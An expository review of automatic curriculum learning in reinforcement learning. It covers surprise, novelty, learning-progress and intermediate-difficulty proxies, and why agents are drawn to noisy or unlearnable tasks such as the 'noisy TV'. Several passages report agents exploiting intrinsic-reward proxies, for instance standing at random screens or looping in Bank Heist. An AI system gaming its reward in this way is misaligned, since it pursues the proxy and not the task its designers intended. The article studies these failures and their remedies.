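# Learning-progress and novelty curricula, and their attraction to noisy or unlearnable tasks

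## Choosing practice tasks without knowing which are useful

In machine learning, a curriculum is a rule for choosing which tasks a learner practises and when. For a long time, people wrote these rules by hand. *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL* (Portelas, Colas and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to a 1985 scheme for training a controller to balance a pole on a cart, which began with long, light poles and gradually moved to shorter, heavier ones. In an automatic curriculum, an algorithm picks each task based on how the learner has done so far.

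The algorithm cannot directly measure which task would help the learner most, so it relies on a proxy, such as how badly the learner predicts what happens, how often it succeeds, or how fast its scores are rising. All of these proxies can mislead. In the best-known failure, the learner keeps returning to something random, which stays surprising even though there is nothing to learn from it.

### Students, teachers and tasks

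Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, or *agent*, receives an observation, takes an action, and gets back a new observation and a number, the *reward*. It chooses actions using a *policy*, which gives a probability to every available action for each observation. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. One attempt from start to finish is an *episode*.

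A *task* is the set of conditions that define an episode. Portelas and colleagues follow the field's usual practice and represent a task as a Markov decision process with five parts: the possible states, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward for each action in each state, and the distribution of starting states. Changing any part makes a different task. Some tasks involve luck, because the same action in the same state can lead to different next states. In the simplest tasks, an episode either succeeds or fails, and the *success rate* is the agent's current probability of success.

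Trial and error needs some successes to learn from, and on a hard task there may be none. Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017), in *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, note that the number of attempts an agent needs acting at random grows exponentially with the number of steps to the reward. The hardest maze in their series, built in the video game Minecraft, had four rooms in a row with lava and walls between them, and an agent that practised only on this maze made no progress. When the agent started with a single room containing a target and worked through three intermediate layouts, it learned the four-room maze to an acceptable level.

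Matiisen and colleagues call the agent in training the *student* and the algorithm that picks its tasks the *teacher*. The two interact in a loop:

1. The teacher picks a task.
2. The student practises it for a while.
3. The teacher receives the student's score, for instance the total reward in an episode.
4. The teacher uses the scores so far to pick the next task.

The "teacher" algorithm starts with a list or a range of tasks and, in the usual setting, no information about which are easy, whereas a human tutor has usually mastered the subject. It also has no access to the weights of the student's neural network. General methods for solving this kind of decision problem need many rounds of practice, but the teacher has only one attempt because the goal is to train a single student once.

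### What makes a task useful now

A curriculum is meant to improve the student's performance on a set of target tasks. Portelas and colleagues state this as the problem of finding the task-selection rule that maximises that performance after N training steps. The targets may be one hard task, as in the Minecraft maze, or every task the teacher can choose. Developmental roboticists call a version of the second case the *strategic student problem*, in which a learner has a fixed number of practice sessions and tries to end with the highest average competence over all the tasks.

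The *useful difficulty* of a task, at a given moment, is the expected gain on the target tasks from practising it now. Written out, for a task T:

useful difficulty of T = E[final target performance, if the student practises T now] − E[final target performance, if it skips that practice]

E stands for the expected value, since training involves chance. The word "final" matters because practising a two-room maze may not immediately improve the student's success in a four-room maze, yet may be the only way to eventually solve it. A gain measured straight after practice would therefore miss much of the benefit of the easier maze.

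That is also why useful difficulty takes so much training to measure. The hand-made Minecraft curriculum ran for two million steps. Suppose a teacher chose among the same five layouts every 10,000 steps, making 200 choices. To measure useful difficulty at each choice, one would copy the student five times, have each copy practise a different layout, and train every copy to the end of the course. With an average of a million steps remaining, this would take about a billion steps, five hundred times the length of the run that the measurements were supposed to shorten. Each measurement would still come from a single run, so it would be affected by chance, and it would depend on a guess about how the teacher would choose for the rest of the course.

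A less demanding approach is to watch the student's success on the final task and favour whatever practice improves it. Matiisen and colleagues considered this and rejected it, because at first the student may score zero on the final task whatever it practises, which leaves the teacher no basis for choosing. They instead maximised the sum of scores over all the tasks, assuming that the final task contains the elements of the earlier ones. This sum is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of one that cannot be measured directly. Every practical teacher uses a proxy. It need not equal useful difficulty, but it must rank the tasks in roughly the right order, which is harder when the student can learn nothing from some of them.

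### Four meanings of "unlearnable"

The word "unlearnable" covers several situations that have little in common except that practice seems not to pay.

An *impossible task* is one that no policy available to the student can complete, so whether a task is impossible depends partly on the student's make-up. In *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments*, Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2019) trained simulated walkers on tracks with stumps of varying height and spacing. Some walkers had legs half the normal length, which made most of the range of tracks impossible for them. The teacher treated the student as a black box, so it started without this information.

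In a *stochastic task*, the outcome depends partly on chance that no policy can remove. The extreme case is calling a coin flip, where every policy succeeds half the time. In most games of chance, skill makes some difference. If good play can raise the success rate in a card game from 0.3 to at most 0.6, the game is worth practising until the student reaches 0.6. Further practice is pointless, even though the student still loses four games in ten. Random results alone are therefore a poor reason to drop a task.

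*Unpredictable observations* concern what the student sees and may have no bearing on whether it succeeds. For example, a maze might have a television on one wall showing static. The student can learn the route to the exit, but no model can predict the next picture on the screen. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) represents this by splitting the next observation into two terms, o′ = g(s′, a) + ε. A model can learn g, which depends on the new state s′ and the action a. The noise ε has nothing to do with how the environment works. It may always be present, like a television left on, or the agent may trigger it by an action, such as pressing a button on the remote control. The noise causes problems only for proxies that depend on predicting or comparing observations, so a proxy that counts arrivals at the exit is unaffected.

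Finally, some tasks *cannot be learned yet*. The four-room maze was one of these for a beginner. Direct practice produced no progress, but if the teacher had dropped the maze for good on that evidence, it would have discarded the task the course was meant to teach. Such a task can have the same scores as an impossible one, because the success rate on both stays at zero.

### Two dice

The trouble with random outcomes and random observations stems from the difference between two kinds of uncertainty. More data would remove *reducible* (epistemic) uncertainty, but *irreducible* (aleatoric) uncertainty remains however much data comes in.

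A student has to predict the rolls of two dice, one fair and one loaded. The loaded die comes up six half the time and shows each of the other faces one time in ten. The student starts with a model that gives every face of both dice a probability of 1/6. A standard measure of surprise, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the face that came up. At the start, the surprise of each roll of either die is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

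As rolls of the loaded die accumulate, the model approaches the true odds, and the average surprise falls from 2.58 bits to about 2.16. The 0.42 bits of difference were reducible. The remaining 2.16 bits are irreducible, because even a student with a perfect model of this die can't be certain of the next roll. For the fair die, the average surprise stays at 2.58 bits because the starting model was already right, although it takes some rolls to confirm that. The two dice are therefore equally surprising at the start, but once the model has learned the loaded die's odds, the fair die is more surprising, even though it has no pattern to learn.

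Prediction error, the gap between what a model predicts and what the agent then observes, mixes the two kinds together, and in practice it has other sources too. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four: too little data, real randomness, a model that lacks the necessary information or is too simple, and a training process that fails to find the best version of the model. The last two complicate the dice example. If the student's model can only represent dice with equal faces, its surprise at the loaded die will never drop below 2.58 bits, the same as for a fair die, however many times it rolls.

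### The noisy television

The *noisy TV* is a thought experiment about an agent with an *intrinsic reward*, meaning a reward that the agent computes for itself. Here the reward is the agent's own prediction error, so the agent gets more reward where its model predicts badly. The agent is in a maze that contains a television showing static. In the corridors, the reward works as intended. The model predicts badly at first, so the agent explores, and as the predictions improve, the reward falls and the agent moves on. In front of the television, the predictions never improve, so the reward stays high. Training that maximises the reward will eventually produce a policy of standing in front of the television. A coin that the agent could toss repeatedly would have the same effect.

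In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991), Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist then in Munich, proposed rewarding an agent for its model's errors. The "boredom" in the title refers to the loss of reward once the model has learned to predict accurately. In a second paper that year, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, he described a flaw in this approach. If an environment has some randomness, the controller will focus on the parts that are "inherently unpredictable" and keep collecting reward even though nobody can expect the model to improve. He added that other parts may be learnable but difficult, so a system that should start with the easy parts needs some estimate of how hard each will be. He proposed rewarding improvement in the model instead of its errors.

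That paper has no television in it, but *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) describes an agent in front of a screen of white noise. It also describes the opposite failure, an agent that always stays in the dark, where everything is predictable and equally uninteresting. The current name was in print by 2018, when Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* of "a common thought experiment called the noisy-TV problem". The word "common" suggests that the name was already in use. They also built such a television, which changed channel at random whenever the agent used the action assigned to it. They point out that a weak model or a partial view of the surroundings has the same effect, even if the environment isn't random.

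Hou and colleagues still describe exploration that withstands noisy televisions as an open problem. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) revisit the problem in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, where they work out what curiosity would require of agents built on language models.

### Five tasks

We can compare the proxies with a small example. A student has practised each of five tasks in two successive periods, and the table gives its success rate on each task in each period.

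| Task | What kind of task it is | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mastered | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | Improving with practice | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | A coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | Impossible | 0 | 0 |
| E | Out of reach until the student masters B | 0 | 0 |

The second column is for the reader only. A teacher that relies on scores would have to estimate the true probabilities in the two columns of numbers from a limited number of attempts. Task E follows the idealised curriculum in Matiisen and colleagues, where the student starts to improve on each task only after mastering the one before.

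Suppose the goal is the highest average success rate over all five tasks at the end of training. A good curriculum then picks B now and E later, because B can improve with practice and E can't be learned until B is. Practice can never raise the success rates on C and D, and it can't raise A's above 1.0. A may still deserve occasional practice, since students often lose some of an old skill while learning a new one.

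Researchers have taken four views of how a teacher could choose practice tasks without knowing which are useful. Some think surprise and novelty show which tasks are worth practising, where novelty is how much a state, goal or task differs from past experience. Others favour tasks of intermediate difficulty, which the student completes some of the time. A third group uses *learning progress*, the change over time in performance or prediction error on a task, to separate learnable tasks from noisy ones. A fourth group argues that no record of the student's results is enough and that the teacher needs outside knowledge of the tasks.

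The views differ on two questions. One is whether a teacher can tell measured progress from chance, since a lucky streak on C may look much like the improvement on B. The other is whether a task without measured progress is unlearnable. D and E have identical scores so far, but only D is unlearnable.

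## The view that surprise and novelty mark the tasks worth practising

A student whose scores are all zero can still compare what it expected to see with what it saw. On this view, a large prediction error marks something the student hasn't learned yet, and a novel state marks a place it has rarely visited. Both signals are available from the first step, and nobody has to label the tasks or sort them by difficulty.

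Most methods built on this idea have no separate teacher. They add an intrinsic reward for surprise or novelty to the environment's reward, so the student's own policy leads it to the places where it should practise. In other methods, an algorithm picks explicit goals for the student based on how novel the goals are.

### Exploring without a score

The best evidence comes from games in which rewards are rare. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, trained agents to find a vest in a nine-room map from the video game Doom. The agent got a reward of 1 for reaching the vest and nothing otherwise, and each episode lasted at most 2,100 steps. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest by the shortest route, a standard learning algorithm scored zero, while the same algorithm with a surprise bonus learned to reach the vest every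 time. From 350 steps away, the agent with the bonus got a perfect score in 66% of runs, presumably two out of three, since the paper's plots cover three runs per method.

Pathak and colleagues also trained an agent to play Super Mario Bros. with surprise as its only reward. The agent crossed more than 30% of the first level. It learned to dodge and kill enemies, possibly because dying early confined it to a part of the game it could already predict.

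Burda and colleagues extended the approach to 54 environments. Their agents received no score and no signal that a game had ended, yet the better of two versions collected more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, surprise-driven agents did worse than random ones. In Breakout, hitting bricks produces ever more complicated patterns of remaining bricks, and losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall, so an agent that seeks surprise also stays alive and scores. Burda and colleagues suspect that the agents succeeded partly because designers arrange games so that a player who sees something new is usually playing well. The scores are therefore weaker evidence that seeking surprise helps in environments that nobody designed for a player.

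### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

The Doom and Mario agents used a design called the *Intrinsic Curiosity Module* (ICM), which avoids predicting raw images. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze, which would hold an agent with a reward for errors in pixels much as a noisy TV would, although the leaves make no difference to it. They wanted the model to cover only what the agent can control and what can affect it. After each action, the module works as follows:

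1. A neural network turns the observations before and after the action into two lists of numbers, called *features*.
2. An *inverse model* takes both lists and guesses which action the agent took. Training on this guess also adjusts the network in step 1, so the features come to hold whatever helps to identify the action.
3. A *forward model* takes the earlier list and the action, and predicts the later list.
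4. The error of the forward model becomes the intrinsic reward:

r = (η/2) ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ(s′) is the feature vector of the new observation, φ̂(s′) is the forward model's prediction of it, and η is a constant that scales the bonus. Moving leaves don't help identify the agent's action, so training doesn't push the network to encode them.

To test this, Pathak and colleagues replaced 40% of the agent's view in Doom with white noise. The ICM agent still got a perfect score when it started 270 steps from the goal. An agent that predicted pixels struggled, though it had managed the same task without the noise.

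### Random Network Distillation

*Random Network Distillation* (RND), which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, drops the prediction of what happens next. It uses two neural networks:

1. The *target network* starts with random weights and never changes. It turns each observation into a list of numbers that have no particular meaning.
2. The *predictor network* trains to reproduce the target's output on the observations that the agent collects.
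3. The squared difference between the two outputs is the intrinsic reward.

A neural network usually does better on inputs like those it has trained on, so its error is small for familiar observations and large for new ones. Burda and colleagues checked this by training a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with varying numbers of another digit. The predictor's error on unseen examples of that other digit fell as the number of training examples of it rose. The bonus therefore works as a rough visit count in settings where the agent hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice. The target always gives the same output for the same observation, so the prediction problem itself involves no chance.

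The table compares the final average scores of three agents on six Atari games with rare rewards: RND, an otherwise similar agent whose bonus came from a forward model, and an agent with no bonus.

| Game | RND | Forward-model bonus | No bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
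| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the player collects keys and avoids traps in a series of rooms, RND beat the average human score. Burda and colleagues knew of no earlier method that had done so without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. These results explain why researchers still use RND as a point of comparison.

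The forward-model agent did worse in that game than the agent with no bonus. By the end of training, it was moving back and forth between two rooms. The experiments used "sticky actions", a standard way of adding randomness in which the game sometimes repeats the player's previous action. This made the boundary between rooms an unintended noisy TV, because the agent's model could not predict whether one more step would take the agent into the next room.

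### Why noise attracts

The attraction follows from a short calculation. Let y be an outcome, ŷ the model's prediction of it, and m the true average of y in that situation. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(y − ŷ)²] = (m − ŷ)² + E[(y − m)²]

The cross term disappears because y − m averages to zero. Training moves ŷ towards m, so the reducible part, (m − ŷ)², shrinks and leaves only the variance of the outcome. An agent rewarded for the whole error will therefore eventually go wherever the variance is highest.

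In the five-task example, y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so its variance is p(1 − p) when the success rate is p. Suppose the student's model starts by predicting 0.5 for every task, and the success rates stay at their second-period values while the model learns them.

| Task | Success rate | Error at the start | Reducible part | Error of a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (mastered) | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
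| B (improving) | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| C (coin flip) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| D (impossible) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| E (out of reach for now) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Once the model has learned the success rates, a teacher that picks the task with the largest prediction error will always choose the coin flip, task C. Without C, it would correctly choose B, so prediction error can be a good proxy for whether a task is worth practising in a world with little randomness.

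Removing the irreducible part of the prediction error doesn't fully solve the problem. The reducible part is largest for A, D and E, and small for B. A student that discovers it always fails at D has learned something about the world, but more practice at D won't help it. Prediction error concerns what the student's model doesn't know, but a curriculum must also account for what the student could learn to do.

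### A television in the maze

Burda and colleagues did not see agents drawn to noise in the games of their large-scale study, so they built a 3D maze to produce the effect. The maze had nine rooms, and the agent could move forwards, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 on arrival. Agents with only this reward never found the goal. Agents that also received a surprise bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

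Burda and colleagues then added their channel-changing television and tested two kinds of surprise bonus, one using ICM's inverse-model features and the other using features from a random network. The television drastically slowed learning with both. The published learning curves don't show permanent capture, because some agents learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training. These agents also had a real reward to find, whereas an agent rewarded only for surprise would have had less incentive to leave the television.

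*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes a similar problem with an action for firing a weapon, and avoids much of it by measuring novelty as the number of steps between views. The view after a shot is only one step from the view before it, so the later view earns no bonus.

### Novelty as a way of choosing goals

The television's effect on a curriculum is clearest when an algorithm picks the student's goals directly. *GRIMGEP* (Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer, 2020) studies agents that choose an image from their own past observations and then try to reach a state that looks like it. The agents receive no list of tasks and no reward for any task.

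Kovač and colleagues tested two ways of picking novel images. Skewfit, an existing method, trains a model of how probable each image is and favours the improbable ones. The other method, CountBased, shrinks each image to a three-by-three grid of colours and favours images whose grids have rarely come up.

The environment had three rooms and 14 objects, including a television that the agent could switch on. The screen then showed a random picture from a collection of 50,000, with a 10% chance of a new one at every later step. Each picture was novel, so both methods kept choosing pictures on the television as goals. The agent couldn't control which picture came up, so these goals were almost impossible to reach. Kovač and colleagues tested the agents on 20 images of the other objects. They scored how well the objects in view at the end of an attempt matched those in the image, with 1 as a perfect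 score.

GRIMGEP, their remedy, keeps the novelty method but limits where it can look. It chooses each goal in four steps:

1. It sorts all the images seen so far into clusters, using features from an object detector that other researchers had already trained on photographs.
2. For each cluster, it looks up past attempts at goals of that kind and calculates the *absolute learning progress* (ALP), the size of the change in performance whether up or down. It splits the recent record into an older and a newer half and takes the difference between their averages: ALP = |average of older half − average of newer half|.
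3. It picks a cluster, favouring those with high ALP.
4. The novelty method picks a goal from that cluster only.

Attempts to match pictures on the television keep failing at about the same rate, so that cluster should have an absolute learning progress (ALP) near zero. ALP is high for clusters where the agent is improving or forgetting, and the agent returns to both. Portelas and colleagues also used ALP to train simulated walkers, in an algorithm called ALP-GMM.

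The results below come from 15 runs per method, after 1,000 rounds of training. The table includes two versions of Skewfit, one set to favour novelty weakly and the other strongly.

| Method | Test score alone | Test score with GRIMGEP | Television goals alone | Television goals with GRIMGEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CountBased | 0.147 | 0.477 | 80% | 10% |
| Skewfit, weaker novelty | 0.332 | 0.516 | 45% | 10% |
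| Skewfit, stronger novelty | 0.369 | 0.537 | 23% | 15% |

All the differences between the plain and GRIMGEP versions were statistically significant. As the plain agents spent more of their practice on the television, they also lost skills they had already learned.

It is less clear that learning progress kept the agents away from the television. Kovač and colleagues also ran a version of GRIMGEP with CountBased that chose clusters at random instead of by ALP, and it didn't choose too many television goals either. The agent started each episode facing a clock, so many clusters consisted mostly of pictures of the clock, and choosing among clusters at random mostly led to clock goals. ALP helped by pushing the agent beyond the clock to objects in the other rooms. The clustering also depended on a pretrained object detector, which gave the algorithm some outside knowledge of what an object looks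 like.

### Repairs that keep the surprise

Other researchers have tried to remove the noise from the bonus itself, without measuring progress. ICM, an early attempt, uses features that exclude noise unrelated to the agent's actions, but they still include noise from a television that the agent controls with a remote. If the picture changes whenever the agent presses the button, the change helps the inverse model identify the action, so training makes the features encode the picture. Burda and colleagues point out that such features may also omit important things that the agent cannot immediately affect.

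*Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) reports a trap for ICM-style features in an unmodified Atari game, Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car around a maze and robs banks. The banks move to random places when the player leaves the maze and comes back, and the agent cannot predict when its dynamite will explode. An agent rewarded only with the surprise bonus kept leaving and re-entering the maze while dropping dynamite.

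RND's fixed target should in principle resist noise, but the predictor still has to learn the target's output for every new image. Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action to Mario and Space Invaders that replaced the next frame with random photographs, and it trapped agents using RND as well as those using ICM-style features. They suggest that RND remains vulnerable when a trap contains many novel states. A more recent variant, *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), changes how the target produces its output, but this is meant to fix a different weakness, inconsistency in the bonus.

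#### Disagreement between models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, train five forward models instead of one. Each starts from different weights and trains on a different random sample of the agent's experience. The bonus is the variance of their predictions:

r = average over the models of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²

Here fᵢ(s, a) is one model's prediction for action a in state s, and f̄(s, a) is the average prediction of all five. The models disagree in unfamiliar situations. With enough data on a random outcome, they should all converge to its average, so the disagreement disappears even though they all still predict badly. The formula also doesn't need the actual next observation, so the policy can be trained more directly and efficiently. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta used this method on a real robot arm. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised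 World Models* (2020) relies on the same argument for an agent that plans towards states where it expects its models to disagree.

If each model estimates a task's success rate p from a random resample of n attempts, the variance between their estimates is about p(1 − p)/n. After 100 coin flips this is 0.0025, while the prediction error stays at 0.25. A teacher that always picks the task with the most disagreement therefore won't get stuck on the coin. But as long as B's success rate stays at 0.3, the teacher will keep 0.25/n for the coin roughly equal to 0.21/n for B, where n is the number of attempts at each task, so the coin will get about 54% of the practice on these two tasks. Hou and colleagues, who propose a rival method called Learning Progress Monitoring, likewise argue that agents given bonuses based on uncertainty eventually escape noisy televisions, but need a lot of experience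 and computation to do it.

Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, note that large ensembles of models are hard to train and that their members often converge on the same outputs too early. The bonus for disagreement then disappears in places where the agent still has something to learn.

#### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues estimate the irreducible part of the error directly. Their network predicts both the next observation and the variance of its own error. The bonus is the squared error minus η times the predicted variance, averaged over the observation. With η at 1 and a perfect variance estimate, the bonus for the coin flip would be 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

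They first tried this on pairs of handwritten digits, in which a 0 was always followed by the same 0 and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary network kept giving a much larger bonus for the random pairs, while the new network learned to give both kinds about the same. In grid mazes with four or six rooms, they then added an action that filled about half of the next observation with random values. This action made the agent with ordinary surprise visit far fewer places, but hardly affected the new agent.

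The method relies on a good estimate of the variance, which Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge is not guaranteed, especially in situations unlike those the network has trained on. A curious agent is supposed to seek out such situations. If the network counts error that more training would reduce as noise, the bonus disappears too soon. The choice of η also matters. In Mario and Space Invaders they set it to 2, so noise with a correctly estimated variance produced a negative bonus. This gave the agent a reason to avoid anything random, including things it might need to understand.

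#### Explaining outcomes in hindsight

Jarrett and colleagues start with the example of a player who bets that a hidden die shows six, and loses. Nobody could have predicted the loss, but a player who knows the rules can infer afterwards that the die showed something from one to five, which fully explains it. If the player doesn't know the rules, the loss remains puzzling, and they may learn something from further bets.

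Their method replaces prediction with this kind of explanation. After each step, one network computes a "hindsight" vector from the state, the action and the outcome. Another network reconstructs the outcome from the state, the action and this vector, and the reconstruction error goes into the bonus. If the vector simply copied the outcome, reconstruction would be trivial and the agent would never get a bonus, so a further term penalises any information in the vector that the state and action could have supplied. Ideally, the vector then holds only the random part of the outcome, and the remaining error comes from what the agent hasn't learned. Jarrett and colleagues prove that the bonus falls to zero at the networks' best settings, provided that the networks can represent the true process.

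They added the method to BYOL-Explore, an agent with a prediction-error bonus, and compared the resulting hindsight agent with the original in a small maze with several kinds of noise. When doing nothing produced a layer of random pixels, BYOL-Explore did nothing endlessly. RND also performed badly, but the hindsight agent explored as well as it did without noise. In Montezuma's Revenge with sticky actions and no game reward, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, while the hindsight agent reached most of the rooms.

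These are the best results of the repairs described here, though they come from three runs per setting, and a wider test on ten Atari games used one run per game. The Bank Heist results are harder to interpret because a high score in that game is poor evidence that an agent has escaped the noise. Jarrett and colleagues use the game score to measure exploration and report far higher scores for the hindsight agent. But Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that the trap itself can produce a high score, because banks sometimes reappear on top of the car. Their own agent covered more of the maze than the trapped one but scored lower.

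### When the surprise runs out

A bonus can also disappear while there is still something to learn. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this as a serious drawback of RND, whose predictor network eventually generalises well enough that the bonus fades. In the noise-free version of their maze, Jarrett and colleagues saw RND reach every area and then stop exploring, which does no harm in a small maze once the agent has seen all of it.

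It does matter when the agent faces an obstacle that it can't yet pass. Mario's first level has a pit 38% of the way through, and jumping it takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. The agent of Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues never got across, so nothing beyond the pit could surprise it. Another agent, trained on the first level, covered an average distance of 319 on the third. After further training on the third level with surprise as its only reward, it covered only 97.5. It couldn't get past a certain point and everything before that point was already familiar, so it had almost no reward left and its policy deteriorated. Task E would put a student in the same position, since failure at E becomes predictable long before the student has mastered B.

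RND had a similar limit in Montezuma's Revenge. The first level has four keys and six doors, each key opens one door, and the final room lies behind two of the doors. To reach it, the agent has to save keys by leaving two easier doors shut, although opening them would bring an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues found that the novelty bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh that reward, and the agent only rarely found the strategy by chance.

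## The view that tasks of intermediate difficulty are the right ones

A teacher can count the student's successes instead of measuring surprise. On this view, the student should practise the tasks it sometimes completes and skip those it has mastered or always fails. The *intermediate-difficulty band* is the range of success rates at which a task counts as neither too easy nor too hard.

### How Goal GAN works

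*Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into an algorithm called Goal GAN. Each task is to reach a goal, which is a region of the state space. For a walking robot, a goal might be every state in which the centre of its body is within half a metre of a certain point. The student gets a reward of 1 for entering the region, which ends the episode, and nothing if it runs out of time. Its expected reward on a goal therefore equals its success rate. The aim is to maximise *coverage*, the average success rate over all the goals.

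A goal g is in the band when

0.1 ≤ P(the current student reaches g in time) ≤ 0.9

The lower limit ensures the student earns enough reward to learn from. The upper limit stops the student from repeating a few goals it has already mastered.

There are infinitely many possible goals, so the teacher can't keep a list of those in the band. Instead it learns to produce them with a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), a pair of neural networks best known for generating realistic images. The *generator* turns random numbers into goals, and the *discriminator* scores how suitable each goal looks. A round of training has four steps:

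1. The generator proposes 200 goals, and the teacher adds 100 from earlier rounds.
2. The student practises on this mixture for five updates of its policy, with 100 episodes per update.
3. The teacher calculates the fraction of successes on each goal. It gives the goal the label y = 1 if the fraction is in the band, and y = 0 otherwise.
4. The generator and discriminator train on the labelled goals.

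The discriminator D minimises the sum of two averages, one over the goals the student has just practised and one over newly generated goals G(z), where z is the random input:

average of [ y(D(g) − 1)² + (1 − y)(D(g) + 1)² ] + average of (D(G(z)) + 1)²

The discriminator learns to output 1 for goals in the band of intermediate difficulty, and −1 for goals outside it and for any goal the generator produces. The generator minimises the average of D(G(z))², which pulls the discriminator's output on generated goals towards 0, midway between the two targets. The output is 0 where the discriminator can't distinguish generated goals from goals in the band. Florensa and colleagues added a term for negative examples, which an ordinary GAN lacks, because the student's practice produces many unsuitable goals and few suitable ones.

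The labels are rough because the teacher reuses the episodes from step 2 to save practice time, so most success rates are averages of at most four attempts. Four attempts can only give a success rate of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so limits of 0.2 and 0.8 would sort the goals exactly as 0.1 and 0.9 do. In practice, a goal is in the band if the student has both reached it and missed it at least once.

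The 100 old goals protect against forgetting. The teacher stores a goal only if it is far enough from every goal already stored, to avoid filling the store with near-copies. An untrained student would fail at almost any goal chosen at random, so for the first round the teacher trains the generator to propose goals like the states the student visits while attempting random goals.

### Ants, mazes and impossible goals

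The main tests used a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", with eight motorised joints. In one environment it had to reach any point in an open square 10 metres wide, and in the other any point in a U-shaped maze. Florensa and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds and compared Goal GAN with four alternatives:

- *Uniform sampling* chose goals at random from the whole space. It did very badly, because most goals were impossible or beyond the current student.
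- *Uniform sampling with a distance reward* also penalised the ant at every step for its distance from the goal. The ant learned to stand still.
- *Asymmetric self-play* trained a second agent to set the goals. It did better, but the second agent needed as many episodes as the student, and the published curves leave these out.
- *SAGG-RIAC*, an older method based on learning progress, divided the space into regions. It kept returning to areas that it had already divided finely, so it expanded slowly.

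Goal GAN learned faster than all four in both environments. In the maze, the goals moved along the corridor as the ant improved. Only about 20% of the generated goals were in the band at any time, so most of the practice went to goals that were too easy or too hard. Even so, Goal GAN did nearly as well as an idealised teacher that drew random goals and tested them until it had enough from the band. That teacher needed orders of magnitude more attempts for the testing alone. A version of Goal GAN that ignored the labels and imitated every goal from the previous round did worse, which suggests that selecting goals from the band contributed to the result.

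A third test used a simple moving point instead of the ant, in a maze with several branching paths, where suitable goals appeared in several places at once. In the run the paper illustrates, coverage rose from 0.014 in the first round to 0.53 by the tenth, 0.78 by the thirtieth and 0.98 by the hundredth.

The last test included impossible goals. Florensa and colleagues confined the point to a narrow strip of a larger space and increased the number of dimensions, which reduced the share of the space the student could reach from 20% in two dimensions to about 0.02% in six. Across five runs per setting, uniform sampling deteriorated as this share shrank, but Goal GAN lost much less coverage. The student never reaches an impossible goal, so the teacher labels it 0 and the generator learns to avoid that part of the space, without anyone having to specify the limits in advance.

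Goals that the student can't reach yet get the same label. Goal GAN can recover these goals by relying on the assumption that a student that has practised some goals will occasionally reach others close by. As the student masters one stretch of corridor, goals in the next stretch reach intermediate difficulty. Task E in the five-task example would need a similar connection to task B, because a teacher that never offers E again can't discover that the student has become ready for it.

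### Why the middle should be best

If the reward is 0 or 1 and the student always fails, the training algorithm can't tell its better attempts from its worse ones. If the student always succeeds, its reward can't increase. At success rates between these extremes, the reward varies from attempt to attempt, and its variance, p(1 − p) for a success rate p, is greatest at p = 0.5.

The connection between variance and learning can be made exact for methods that adjust the policy by following the slope of the success rate. That slope is

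∇p = E[(R − p) ∇log π]

where R is the reward for an attempt and ∇log π is the change to the student's parameters that would make the actions in that attempt more likely. A standard inequality, Cauchy–Schwarz, then gives

‖∇p‖² ≤ p(1 − p) · E‖∇log π‖²

The variance of the outcome thus limits how steeply the success rate can rise. At success rates of 0 and 1 the limit is zero, so a teacher loses little by skipping those tasks for now. The limit is highest at 0.5, but the actual slope can be anywhere below it, including zero. This supports Portelas and colleagues' objection that intermediate difficulty doesn't guarantee progress.

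### A coin never leaves the band

Florensa and colleagues assume that "if a goal is reachable, there exists a policy that does so reliably". They consider this reasonable for any practical robotics problem, and call it key because the teacher keeps setting a goal until the student reaches it consistently. When the assumption holds, a success rate of 0.5 rises towards 1 as the student learns, and the goal eventually leaves the band of intermediate difficulty.

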